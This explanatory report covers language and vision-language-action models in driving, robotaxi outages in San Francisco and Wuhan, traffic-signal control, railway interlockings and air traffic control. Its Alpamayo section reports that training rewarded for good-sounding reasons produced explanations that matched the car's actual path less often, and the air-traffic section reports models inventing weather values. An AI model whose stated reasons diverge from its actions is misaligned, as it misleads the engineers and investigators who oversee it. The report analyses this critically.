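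Open-loop tests also miss errors that build up, as Nvidia explains in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. If the model steers slightly too far left, the next frame of the recording still shows the car in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop simulation, the car ends up where the model steers it. Cao and colleagues ran 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each:

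| Measure | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Came too close to another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The paper's summary describes the second row as a 25% reduction. One percentage point of 75 scenarios is less than one scenario, so this difference could easily be chance. The improvement in staying on the road is more convincing, at four or five scenarios. Nvidia's product page wrongly gives the 35% reduction in leaving the road as a reduction in close encounters. The other cars and pedestrians in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the test car as real ones would.

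Nvidia's larger model performed only slightly better than its smaller one in driving tests. Over 913 simulated scenarios, Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, drove 1.37 km between events (± 0.10), and Alpamayo 2 Super, which has more than three times as many, drove 1.50 km (± 0.13), so the ranges overlap. Their errors in the open-loop test were almost identical, at 0.916 and 0.911 metres. On a test of reasoning about unusual scenes, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433.

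There is little evidence from real roads. Cao and colleagues report that a test car drove through city traffic without anyone intervening, but they don't say how far. According to Il Messaggero's *Xpeng presenta l’architettura Turing Physical AI e svela il robot umanoide IRON*, XPeng says that insurance claims for accidents have fallen by 13.93% since it introduced VLA 2.0 in China. This figure is uninformative unless we know which cars XPeng compared and whether the system was on when they crashed. XPeng also says that its cars went 13 times as far between human interventions on narrow roads after an update, but it gives neither distance. The section on reliability discusses how many kilometres it would take to prove that such a system is safe.

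### Does the written reason match the driving?

A written reason is useful to an engineer or an investigator only if it is related to what the car does. Nvidia tested part of this by using software to convert each predicted path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compare them with the actions in the written reason. An answer scored 1 if both the steering and the speed matched, and 0 otherwise.

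After ordinary training, Alpamayo-R1 averaged 0.62. In one example the reason stated that the car would stop at a stop sign and then drive on, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. At first they rewarded only good reasons, as judged by another AI model:

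| Rewards used in training | Quality of reasons (0–5) | Match with the path (0–1) | Error of the most likely path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Good reasons, match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Good reasons, match, safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

In the second row, the model's reasons became much better, but its driving became slightly less accurate and matched those reasons less often. This should worry anyone who plans to judge a car by its explanations, because a reviewer who read only the text would have thought the model had improved in every respect.

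Rewarding the match fixed most of this, but the test is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured the match with the same rule they used as the reward, and models tend to get good at whatever training rewards. The rule also checks only the action, not the reason for it. If the model writes that it is braking for a pedestrian and the path brakes, that counts as a match, even if the model was responding to the brake lights of the car in front and would have hit the pedestrian had that car not been there.

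To test what causes the car to take a given path, researchers would have to change the image or the written reason. They could remove the pedestrian from the image and see whether the car still brakes, or replace the reason with "the road is clear" and see whether the path changes. Alpamayo's action expert receives both the reason and the images, so the reason can affect the path, but the design doesn't guarantee that it does.

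### Is language worth having in the car?

The case for language is strongest in situations that rarely appear in driving data, like the police officer at the red light. Nobody can record enough of them, but a language model can draw on what people have written about them. Nvidia's results fit this argument, because the gain was larger in difficult scenes (about 12%) than in ordinary ones (about 5%). However, the results don't show whether the model benefits from writing out its reasons while driving or from having learned from good explanations during training. If the benefit comes from training, a carmaker could train the model with reasons but not have it write them while driving, which would save 70 milliseconds each time.

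Critics of the approach usually object first to the delay. Developers can reduce it by removing the text, as XPeng did, or by moving it to a slower system. They could also have the model write a reason only in unusual situations, which Cao and colleagues suggest for future work. But a fast model would first have to recognise the situation as unusual, within a few milliseconds, and fast models do worst in unusual situations.

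Jiang and colleagues also list weak spatial judgement. A language model may correctly describe a gap between two lorries but misjudge whether it is 2.1 or 2.6 metres wide. In Alpamayo, the action expert calculates the path, so the system doesn't rely on the language model to write down distances. This works for steering, but it doesn't help if the written decision to go through the gap was wrong.

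Vision-language-action models can also be confidently wrong. Before reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1 described a construction site as normal traffic and overlooked the barriers. After training, it mentioned the barriers and steered around them. A conventional safety system would probably have stopped the car from hitting them anyway, as it would with other large solid objects. But if the model misreads a gesture or misunderstands a temporary sign, the driver is the only remaining protection at Level 2.

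Explanations made up after the decision are the hardest problem to answer. People also give reasons for their driving that have little to do with what they were thinking, and courts still listen to them. But a company might use millions of machine-written reasons as evidence that its system is safe, whereas a driver makes one statement after a crash. Nvidia already proposes to use such reasons in safety validation. Engineers can use them to find mistakes, for example by searching for clips where the model didn't mention a cyclist. But they aren't worth much as evidence that the car decides for good reasons until someone has run tests like those above to check whether the stated reasons affect what the car does.

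### The rules in Europe, China and the United States

Carmakers in Europe need approval before they sell a driver-assistance system. Much of the law comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN forum in Geneva. Its Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems that steer and control speed, and requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention. According to mobiFlip's *Mercedes-Benz bringt Point-to-Point-Fahrassistenz nach Deutschland* (2026), this regulation is the basis for the new Mercedes system and should make it easier to introduce the system in other European countries. An older rule, Regulation 157, allows Level 3 cars to keep their lane on motorways without supervision. By May 2026, Tesla had permission for its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving, in the Netherlands and Lithuania and had applied for the whole EU, according to To Vima's *Mercedes* (2026).

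China also limits what drivers may leave to the car. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, called VLA 2.0 the start of the Level 4 era, but traffic law restricts it to Level 2. During Il Messaggero's test drive, the car sounded alarms if the driver kept his hands off the wheel for more than 25 seconds, long enough to travel over 800 metres at 120 km/h.

A crash in March 2025 made Chinese regulators stricter. A Xiaomi SU7 was using driver assistance at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province when it came to a lane closed for roadworks. According to data Xiaomi released, the car warned of an obstacle and began to brake, the driver took over, and the car hit a barrier a few seconds after the warning. Three people died. The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving. In December 2025 it approved the first two Level 3 car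 models, for limited use in Chongqing and Beijing. The crash shows how little time a supervising driver may have to react, although the Xiaomi's system was not a VLA model.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, without government approval before sale. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, can investigate afterwards and require a recall. It also makes companies report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. Kelley Blue Book notes that Mercedes could sell its Level 3 system only in Nevada and parts of California. A Level 2 system faces fewer obstacles, and the company largely decides how strictly the system supervises the driver. Mercedes, unlike Tesla, will require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in cities.

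In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights. An investigator would want to know whether the software failed to detect the light or detected it and drove on. A VLA model's written reason may be unreliable evidence for this, because at Alpamayo-R1's best consistency score, about one reason in seven would fail to match even the path the car took.

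## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 and Waymo's robotaxis

Because its cars have no driver to take over, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on remote staff to answer the cars' requests for guidance. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and the cars sent more requests than the staff could answer promptly. Some cars waited in the road for a reply, and stopped Waymos blocked fire crews, an ambulance and several buses.

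### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's cars normally drive themselves, continually adjusting to what their sensors detect. When a car's software can't determine with confidence how to proceed, the car contacts a remote assistance agent, who sends back advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Only a separate team in the United States, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car.

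The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes, though, a car switches from closed-loop control to approved action by asking an agent to confirm that it may cross and waiting for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first detailed account of the outage, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

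Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation caused the outage, which began at 1:09 pm according to the electricity company PG&E. Smart Cities Dive reported that it peaked about two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers. The first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo car blocking traffic, which they had to move to make room for other crews, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

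Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of two state agencies that issue robotaxi permits. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, it began to recall some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions.

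At 5:14 pm the city sent an ambulance, which came across a stopped Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43 pm dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline about another Waymo that was blocking Grant Avenue and delaying a crew on its way to a fire. Ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold. By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

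Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to pull over or return to their depots, but this took time. The city received most of its reports of Waymo cars causing problems between 6 and 8 pm, and Mawakana texted the mayor at 8:24 pm that all the locations were clear. Service resumed the next day.

### What Waymo and the city counted

Waymo at first refused to tell the CPUC how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it released some figures. The city replied with its own, and more came out at a City Hall hearing on 2 March, which the county transportation authority (SFCTA) summarised in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

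| What happened on 20 December | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that someone had to retrieve by hand | at least 63 | SFCTA |
| Separate incidents reported to the city, 2 pm to midnight | 42 (6 a week earlier) | SFMTA |
| Incidents in which a Waymo blocked a bus or other transit vehicle | 7 | SFMTA |
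| Calls from city dispatchers to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 h 36 min in total | SFMTA |

The figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, not cars, although SFCTA writes of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis". It comes to about two stops for each car in the area. Waymo points out that the stops include ordinary waits in heavy traffic, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on without a person at the wheel. That share would also include any stop in which a car blocked a junction for half an hour before driving on by itself. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

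The city's figures are probably too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. 911 operators handled about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. SFMTA also admits it can't cleanly separate the problems the cars caused from those the power cut caused. The three delays to emergency crews are better evidence than any of the totals, because the fire department recorded each one with a time and place.

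The hotline failed as well. One city employee spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager who took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". A warning had come six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

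### Why the queue grew

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long each one took, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the cars send 1,200 requests an hour and each takes an agent one minute. One agent can answer 60 an hour, so it takes 20 agents to keep up. With *n* agents, the backlog grows each hour by:

1,200 − 60*n*

Ten agents can answer 600 requests an hour. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait half an hour for an answer.

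The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If 829 moving cars send 1,200 requests an hour, half of them would send 600, the most that ten agents can answer. The queue would therefore level off with about 415 cars, half the fleet, blocking the streets for about 40 minutes each.

On an ordinary day, the same fleet might send 300 requests an hour. That is work for five agents, so ten are usually more than enough. The requests rarely come all at once because the cars' problems, such as a blocked lane or a confusing road sign, are unrelated. The power cut was a common-cause failure because hundreds of cars needed help for the same reason at the same time. Asking for help is a sensible fallback for one car, but it depends on most of the other cars not needing help.

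Stopped robotaxis can also create more work for the staff who help them. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move. If staff answer the oldest request first, they may tell a car to go while the car blocking it is still waiting. Smith presents poor queue management only as a possible explanation.

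### What remains unexplained

Waymo's numbers don't fully explain the backlog. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if an agent had spent a minute on every crossing, the work would have totaled about 117 hours, which 70 agents could finish in an hour and 40 minutes. Either the requests came in a very short burst, or each took much longer than a minute, or only a few agents were free to help San Francisco.

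Another possibility is that the cars had trouble reaching the agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the outage had also knocked out mobile networks, and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states as fact that they did. Waymo's filing mentions no such failure, and its explanation holds only if most of the requests got through. A weak network could have slowed each exchange without cutting it off, but nobody has published the connection records that would show what happened.

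### The large model's part

Waymo uses a large model, the "Waymo Foundation Model", which Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as having a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar to identify the objects around the car. The slow part helps with rare situations. It is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted to driving. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a talk by Waymo's head of machine-learning infrastructure, shows both parts feeding a third network, which produces the driving actions. Some private cars similarly pair a slow adviser with a fast planner.

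According to an engineer's summary of Waymo's article (Gravell, in *Waymo AI*), the cars run smaller models distilled from the large ones, and a separate safety validator checks the driving model's output. Waymo also has a generative model, the Waymo World Model, that produces artificial camera and lidar data for simulations (Waymo, 2026). It could create thousands of junctions with dark traffic lights for practice. That would test how one car drives, but it would not reveal the shortage of agents unless the simulation included them too.

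None of the published accounts attributes the failure to a large model. Waymo says the cars recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases, and that those that got stuck were following a procedure that required them to wait. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. But Waymo hasn't said which part of its software decides when to request confirmation. If the vision-language model contributes to that decision, it may have affected the number of requests. A more capable model might have made fewer requests, but a simple rule or a larger staff could also have prevented the backlog.

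### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out and send that information to its cars, so that they can cross dark junctions without sending a request. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At the hearing, Waymo said it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

Telling the cars about the blackout removes a source of uncertainty common to all of them, which should work better than hiring enough agents for the worst day of the year. It also removes a human check at junctions that are more chaotic than usual. How much that matters depends on how often agents used to tell a car not to cross, and Waymo hasn't published that figure. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars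 safer. Remote staff make mistakes, and the cars may not always catch them. All seven companies questioned by Senator Markey's office claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this.

The new procedure covers only power cuts. Smith wants the industry's definition of a safe stop to exclude stopping in a live traffic lane. He says a car that stops there to wait for help, when a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3, because a Level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe state without help. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want companies to prove they can handle large-scale failures before their fleets grow past a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. San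 Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans and joint exercises with the city.

Waymo's cars have since got stuck in large numbers for other reasons. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, some sat in San Francisco's gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours (Trock 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after a storm because several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

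### The fleet's crash record

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Tsui's talk describes how Waymo calculated an earlier edition of these figures. Waymo compared the crashes its cars had over more than 170 million miles without a human driver, up to December 2025, with those an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

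The company therefore did both the driving and the comparison. The result depends heavily on the estimate for human drivers, who don't report every minor crash. Serious crashes are less affected by this, but there are fewer of them to count. Independent evidence supports at least the trend. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. Raw counts can make Waymo look more dangerous than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, but Waymo also runs by far the largest robotaxi fleet in the state.

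Driverless cars can have a good crash record and still behave dangerously in ways that haven't yet hurt anyone. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering construction zones. Three had driven into a closed section of US Route 101 without hitting anybody. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

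Crash statistics also leave out most of what went wrong on 20 December, because they don't count a car that stands at a junction for half an hour or an ambulance held up behind it. Even if they included such delays, averages per mile would be a poor guide to them. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, so one bad evening barely changes the average, even though it may affect everyone who needs an ambulance that evening at once.

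### The stop in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, many Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan. Police began to receive calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and later attributed the incident to a "system failure". The usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a traffic officer in a video (Reuters, 2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

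The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic (Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). Some waited up to two hours on elevated roads. Police reported no injuries, although iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, mentions several rear-end collisions.

iFeng attributes the stop to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, which triggered a programmed response to halt on the spot. One passenger said that customer service had blamed a network fault. But in September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Baidu still hadn't published the cause. If iFeng is right, the Wuhan failure differs from the one in San Francisco in an important way. More agents would have shortened Waymo's queue, but they couldn't have helped cars that had lost their connection.

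China reacted more strongly than California, suspending new permits for Level 4 cars nationwide (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). It had resumed issuing them by late July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). In August some of Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan, mainly in the suburbs. A draft compulsory national standard, completed in June, would require a car to cope by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. iFeng's summary says only that the car must respond in a "reasonable" way, so it is unclear whether it may still stop in a traffic lane.

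## Traffic signals, railways and air traffic control

Software that runs traffic signals, railway junctions or airspace directs everyone who passes through, so one bad decision can affect many more people than a mistake by the driving model in a robotaxi, which controls one vehicle. On roads and railways, separate equipment blocks the most dangerous commands. Air traffic control has much less of this protection and relies mainly on controllers and pilots to catch mistakes.

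### How a language model picks a green light

According to *Chat2SPaT* (2025), fixed plans for different times and days remain the most common way to control traffic signals, mainly because they are cheap and reliable. Adaptive signals use sensors instead. One standard adaptive rule, max-pressure, compares the queue waiting to enter the junction with the queue on the road beyond it, and gives green where the difference is largest.

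Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLight*, used a language model to choose which traffic gets a green light. Software counts the vehicles queuing and approaching in each lane and writes the counts into a prompt. The prompt also includes a description of the junction, an instruction to give priority to long queues, and a list of four phases, which are sets of movements that can safely have green together. The model writes out its reasoning and names a phase. That phase stays green for 30 seconds, followed by three seconds of yellow and two of red in all directions.

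At one simulated junction with four approaches, the model received these counts:

| Phase | Vehicles queuing | Vehicles approaching |
|---|---|---|
| East and west, straight on | 5 | 5 |
| North and south, straight on | 2 | 7 |
| East and west, turning left | 0 | 1 |
| North and south, turning left | 7 | 3 |

The model chose the left turn from north and south because seven vehicles were queuing there. A one-line program that picks the longest queue would have made the same choice. Max-pressure, which subtracts the number of cars on the exit roads from each queue, might have chosen differently. If six cars were standing on the roads that the left-turning drivers wanted to enter, the difference would be only one, and the five cars going straight on towards an empty road would get the green light. LLMLight's prompt doesn't include counts for the roads beyond the junction.

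Later systems add some of this information. The model in *CoLLMLight* (2025) predicts how each choice would affect neighbouring junctions. In *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model at each junction can also send messages to its neighbours, for example about an approaching ambulance.

### Waiting times in simulation

These studies simulate traffic in CityFlow, using real flows from 12 junctions in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou, China, as a basis. In Hangzhou, Lai and colleagues' best model cut the average wait from 49.6 seconds under max-pressure to 38.6 in one test, and from 70.6 to 64.2 in another. In Jinan, the average wait was about a second shorter than under max-pressure in one test and slightly longer in two.

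In *ProcessLight*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the main language-model systems with older methods. They trained the learning-based controllers on an artificial road network and tested them on the two cities without further training. For Traffic-R1, they had to use the published weights instead of training it themselves.

| Controller | Kind | Jinan, third test | Hangzhou, first test | Hangzhou, second test |
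|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed times | Timetable | 185.0 s | 204.7 s | 137.7 s |
| Max-pressure | Rule | 62.2 s | 47.1 s | 102.1 s |
| Advanced-CoLight | Small neural network | 51.3 s | 33.0 s | 76.5 s |
| LLMLight | Language model | 55.9 s | 40.7 s | 86.1 s |
| CoLLMLight | Language model | 56.6 s | 41.3 s | 74.0 s |
| Traffic-R1 | Language model | 57.7 s | 38.4 s | 80.7 s |
| ProcessLight | Language model | 51.0 s | 32.8 s | 73.1 s |

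All the language models beat max-pressure here, but only ProcessLight beat Advanced-CoLight in every column, and in two columns the margin was less than half a second. Advanced-CoLight is a conventional neural network trained by trial and error. The version Lai and colleagues used has layers only 20 units wide, so it needs a tiny fraction of the computing that the language models need.

The studies also disagree about the older methods. In the first Hangzhou test, Lai and colleagues report an average wait of 49.6 seconds with max-pressure, Zou and colleagues report 21.5 seconds, and Zhao and colleagues report 47.1 seconds. Advanced-CoLight did much worse than max-pressure in Zou and colleagues' version of the test and much better in Zhao and colleagues'. Differences in set-up therefore change the results by more than most of the claimed improvements. The review *Large Multimodal Agents for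 Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports using large AI models to explain incidents and suggest strategies, but doesn't show that they control signals better.

ProcessLight's training method may be more useful than its small lead. The model has to write claims that software can check, such as that one queue is longer than another, and its score drops when a step contains a false claim. The researchers also deleted one reasoning step at a time and measured how much the choice of phase changed. The most influential steps were those about the factor that determined the best phase. Alpamayo's written reasons for driving decisions still need a test of this kind.

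### Ambulances, accidents and marathons

Language models have a clearer advantage when a marathon is passing or an ambulance is stuck, because staff can describe the incident in words, while queue counts don't identify it. Zou and colleagues tested several models on 200 short descriptions drawn from traffic departments' records, and counted an answer as correct if it matched what the traffic managers had done. Traffic-R1 scored 85%, and DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times larger, scored 93%.

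*Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei and Yang, 2026) keeps a conventional signal controller and adds a language model only to help it with incidents. In heavy simulated traffic, an ambulance was delayed 97.6 seconds without the model. With DeepSeek-V3, the delay was 5.2 seconds the first time and zero when the same incident happened again. With GPT-4o, it was 71 seconds the first time and 6.3 seconds the second. In moderate traffic there was little delay to remove, and a version without step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it.

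*VLMLight* also leaves routine traffic to a fast conventional controller. It reports waits up to 65% shorter for emergency vehicles, while performance in ordinary conditions falls by less than 1%. A city would want to compare these systems with signal priority, which many cities already have and which needs no language model. In signal priority, a transmitter in the ambulance requests a green light.

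### What runs on real streets

Traffic-R1 has had a real-world trial at ten junctions in a large Chinese city that its developers don't name. The paper's summary describes the model as managing signals that affect over 55,000 drivers a day. According to the appendix, its role is more limited, because safety and regulatory requirements make "direct, fully online model control" infeasible. For routine traffic, a conventional machine-learning model forecasts the next day's flow, Traffic-R1 drafts a signal plan from the forecast, and experts at the traffic authority approve the plan before it takes effect. During incidents, Traffic-R1 can make immediate adjustments under expert supervision, but the paper doesn't specify whether an expert must approve each one.

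For six weeks the developers alternated weekly between this system and manual control, and measured queues on weekday evenings. The average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 and the longest from 50.3 to 48.1. Daily staff time fell from over two hours to about half an hour. With at most 15 evenings for each method, an unusual week could account for much of the difference in queues. The trial also doesn't show how much the language model contributed beyond the forecast, since a conventional program given the same forecast might have planned equally well.

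Shanghai's police have a much larger programme. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that a "traffic congestion management model" had raised average speeds by 12.9% at 360 junctions, and that the police planned to cover 1,800 by the end of October 2026. Yang (2026), in a Shanghai newspaper, calls it a "large model" that can draft signal plans. The speeds Yang gives, 21.87 km/h before and 24.53 km/h after, amount to a rise of 12.2%. The system initially misclassified cars waiting for pedestrians as a traffic jam, so the police compiled over 6,000 kinds of delay to train it. Neither account says whether the system is a language model or who approves its plans, and neither compares these junctions with similar ones without the system.

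Other programmes that their owners call AI probably use no large model. In Boston, Google's software models traffic patterns and recommends signal timings, according to City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. Beijing's Tongzhou district switches between kinds of adaptive signal control during the day. Both systems use traffic measurements to set timings, as older machine learning and optimisation methods typically do. ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* reports that the Tongzhou system raised speeds by 15.6% and cut travel times by 32.5% on major roads. Over a fixed distance, that rise in speed would shorten a trip by only 13.5%, so the two figures must describe different trips or come from different measurements.

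### What prevents two conflicting greens

A language model can cause a long queue by choosing a bad signal phase, but it shouldn't be able to send two streams of traffic into each other. In LLMLight and its successors, the model can only choose from a fixed list of phases, none of which contains conflicting movements. The signal controller, an ordinary roadside computer, then applies the yellow and all-red periods, whichever phase comes next.

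American signal cabinets usually contain a further safeguard, a separate device called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and compares it with a stored list of greens that may be on together. If two conflicting greens stay on for about half a second, the device disconnects the controller and sets the signals to flashing red, whether the fault comes from a language model, a programming error or a damaged wire.

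These protections don't make the model's choices sensible. A model could leave a side road on red for ten minutes, or hold up an ambulance, without producing a conflict. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) therefore adds a software filter that checks each action before the signals change. Such a filter can enforce a maximum wait, but it can't detect whether the model has misinterpreted a report about an accident.

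### Why railway interlockings follow fixed rules

Railways apply the same idea more strictly. An *interlocking* is the system that prevents signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) describes how it works. When a signaller requests a route, the interlocking checks that the route is available, then moves the points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another, and locks them. The signal turns green only when the points are locked in the right position and the track ahead is clear. After the train has passed, the interlocking releases the route.

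The interlocking at Braine-l'Alleud, a medium-sized Belgian station, has 32 routes, 12 signals, 17 track segments and 12 sets of points, according to *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016). If each set of points has two positions and each segment is either occupied or clear, there are 2²⁹, or about 537 million, combinations. Software can prove mathematically that the interlocking's rules are safe in all of them without testing each one. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (2021) describes such a tool. A group led by Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway infrastructure, approved it for use on signalling projects.

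Nobody can do this for a large language model. Gemma 4's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ different ten-token messages, and the model has no written rules to check. A language model would also add little, because deciding whether a track is clear requires no knowledge of language.

*Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* (2014) cites a division of signalling into three layers: the equipment on the track, the interlocking above it, and a logistics layer that deals with the whole network. Language tasks such as summarising maintenance records, explaining a timetable change or answering passengers belong in or above the logistics layer. If a language model there requested a route, the interlocking could reject the request just as it rejects a signaller's, so a bad request might delay trains but shouldn't make them collide.

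But the interlocking protects only what its rules cover. Track repair crews also depend on written notices of which line is closed and when. A language model that put the wrong line in such a notice could endanger them even if the interlocking worked perfectly.

### Language models as air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart mainly by radioing instructions to pilots, and no equipment checks each instruction against a complete set of rules before the pilot hears it. Software warns controllers of conflicts, and a system on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, but both act late. An incorrect instruction that sounds right is therefore more dangerous in air traffic control than at a road junction.

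Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as air traffic controllers in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*. They transcribed the radio calls from a small plane's tour of San Francisco Bay, gave each model the pilot's calls one at a time, and compared its replies with the real controller's. GPT-5.5, which was not among the nine, rated a sample of 4,500 replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for brevity and for using the aircraft's callsign properly, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 2.86 for correctness.

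A human expert who rated 180 of the replies scored them about a point higher than GPT-5.5 did, but also gave correctness the lowest scores. The expert could see GPT-5.5's scores, which probably brought the two sets of ratings closer. The sample made the models look better than they were, because the researchers chose the replies most similar to the real controller's.

More detailed instructions made the models' replies worse. Under the longest set of rules, models began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a real instruction. Each "Roger" became part of the conversation and made another more likely. At one point a model failed to end the radar service and hand the pilot over to Hayward's controllers. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the right instruction and radio frequency. But the real controller's replies also made models more likely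 to add details such as wind and air pressure, with invented values.

The test was hard partly because the models had no radar, live weather or information about other traffic. A better model wouldn't overcome this, and a human controller without that information would also give bad instructions. On the other hand, the recorded pilot never questioned a strange reply, whereas a real pilot would. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current models should stay outside the control loop, though they could draft routine calls, support training simulators or screen recordings.

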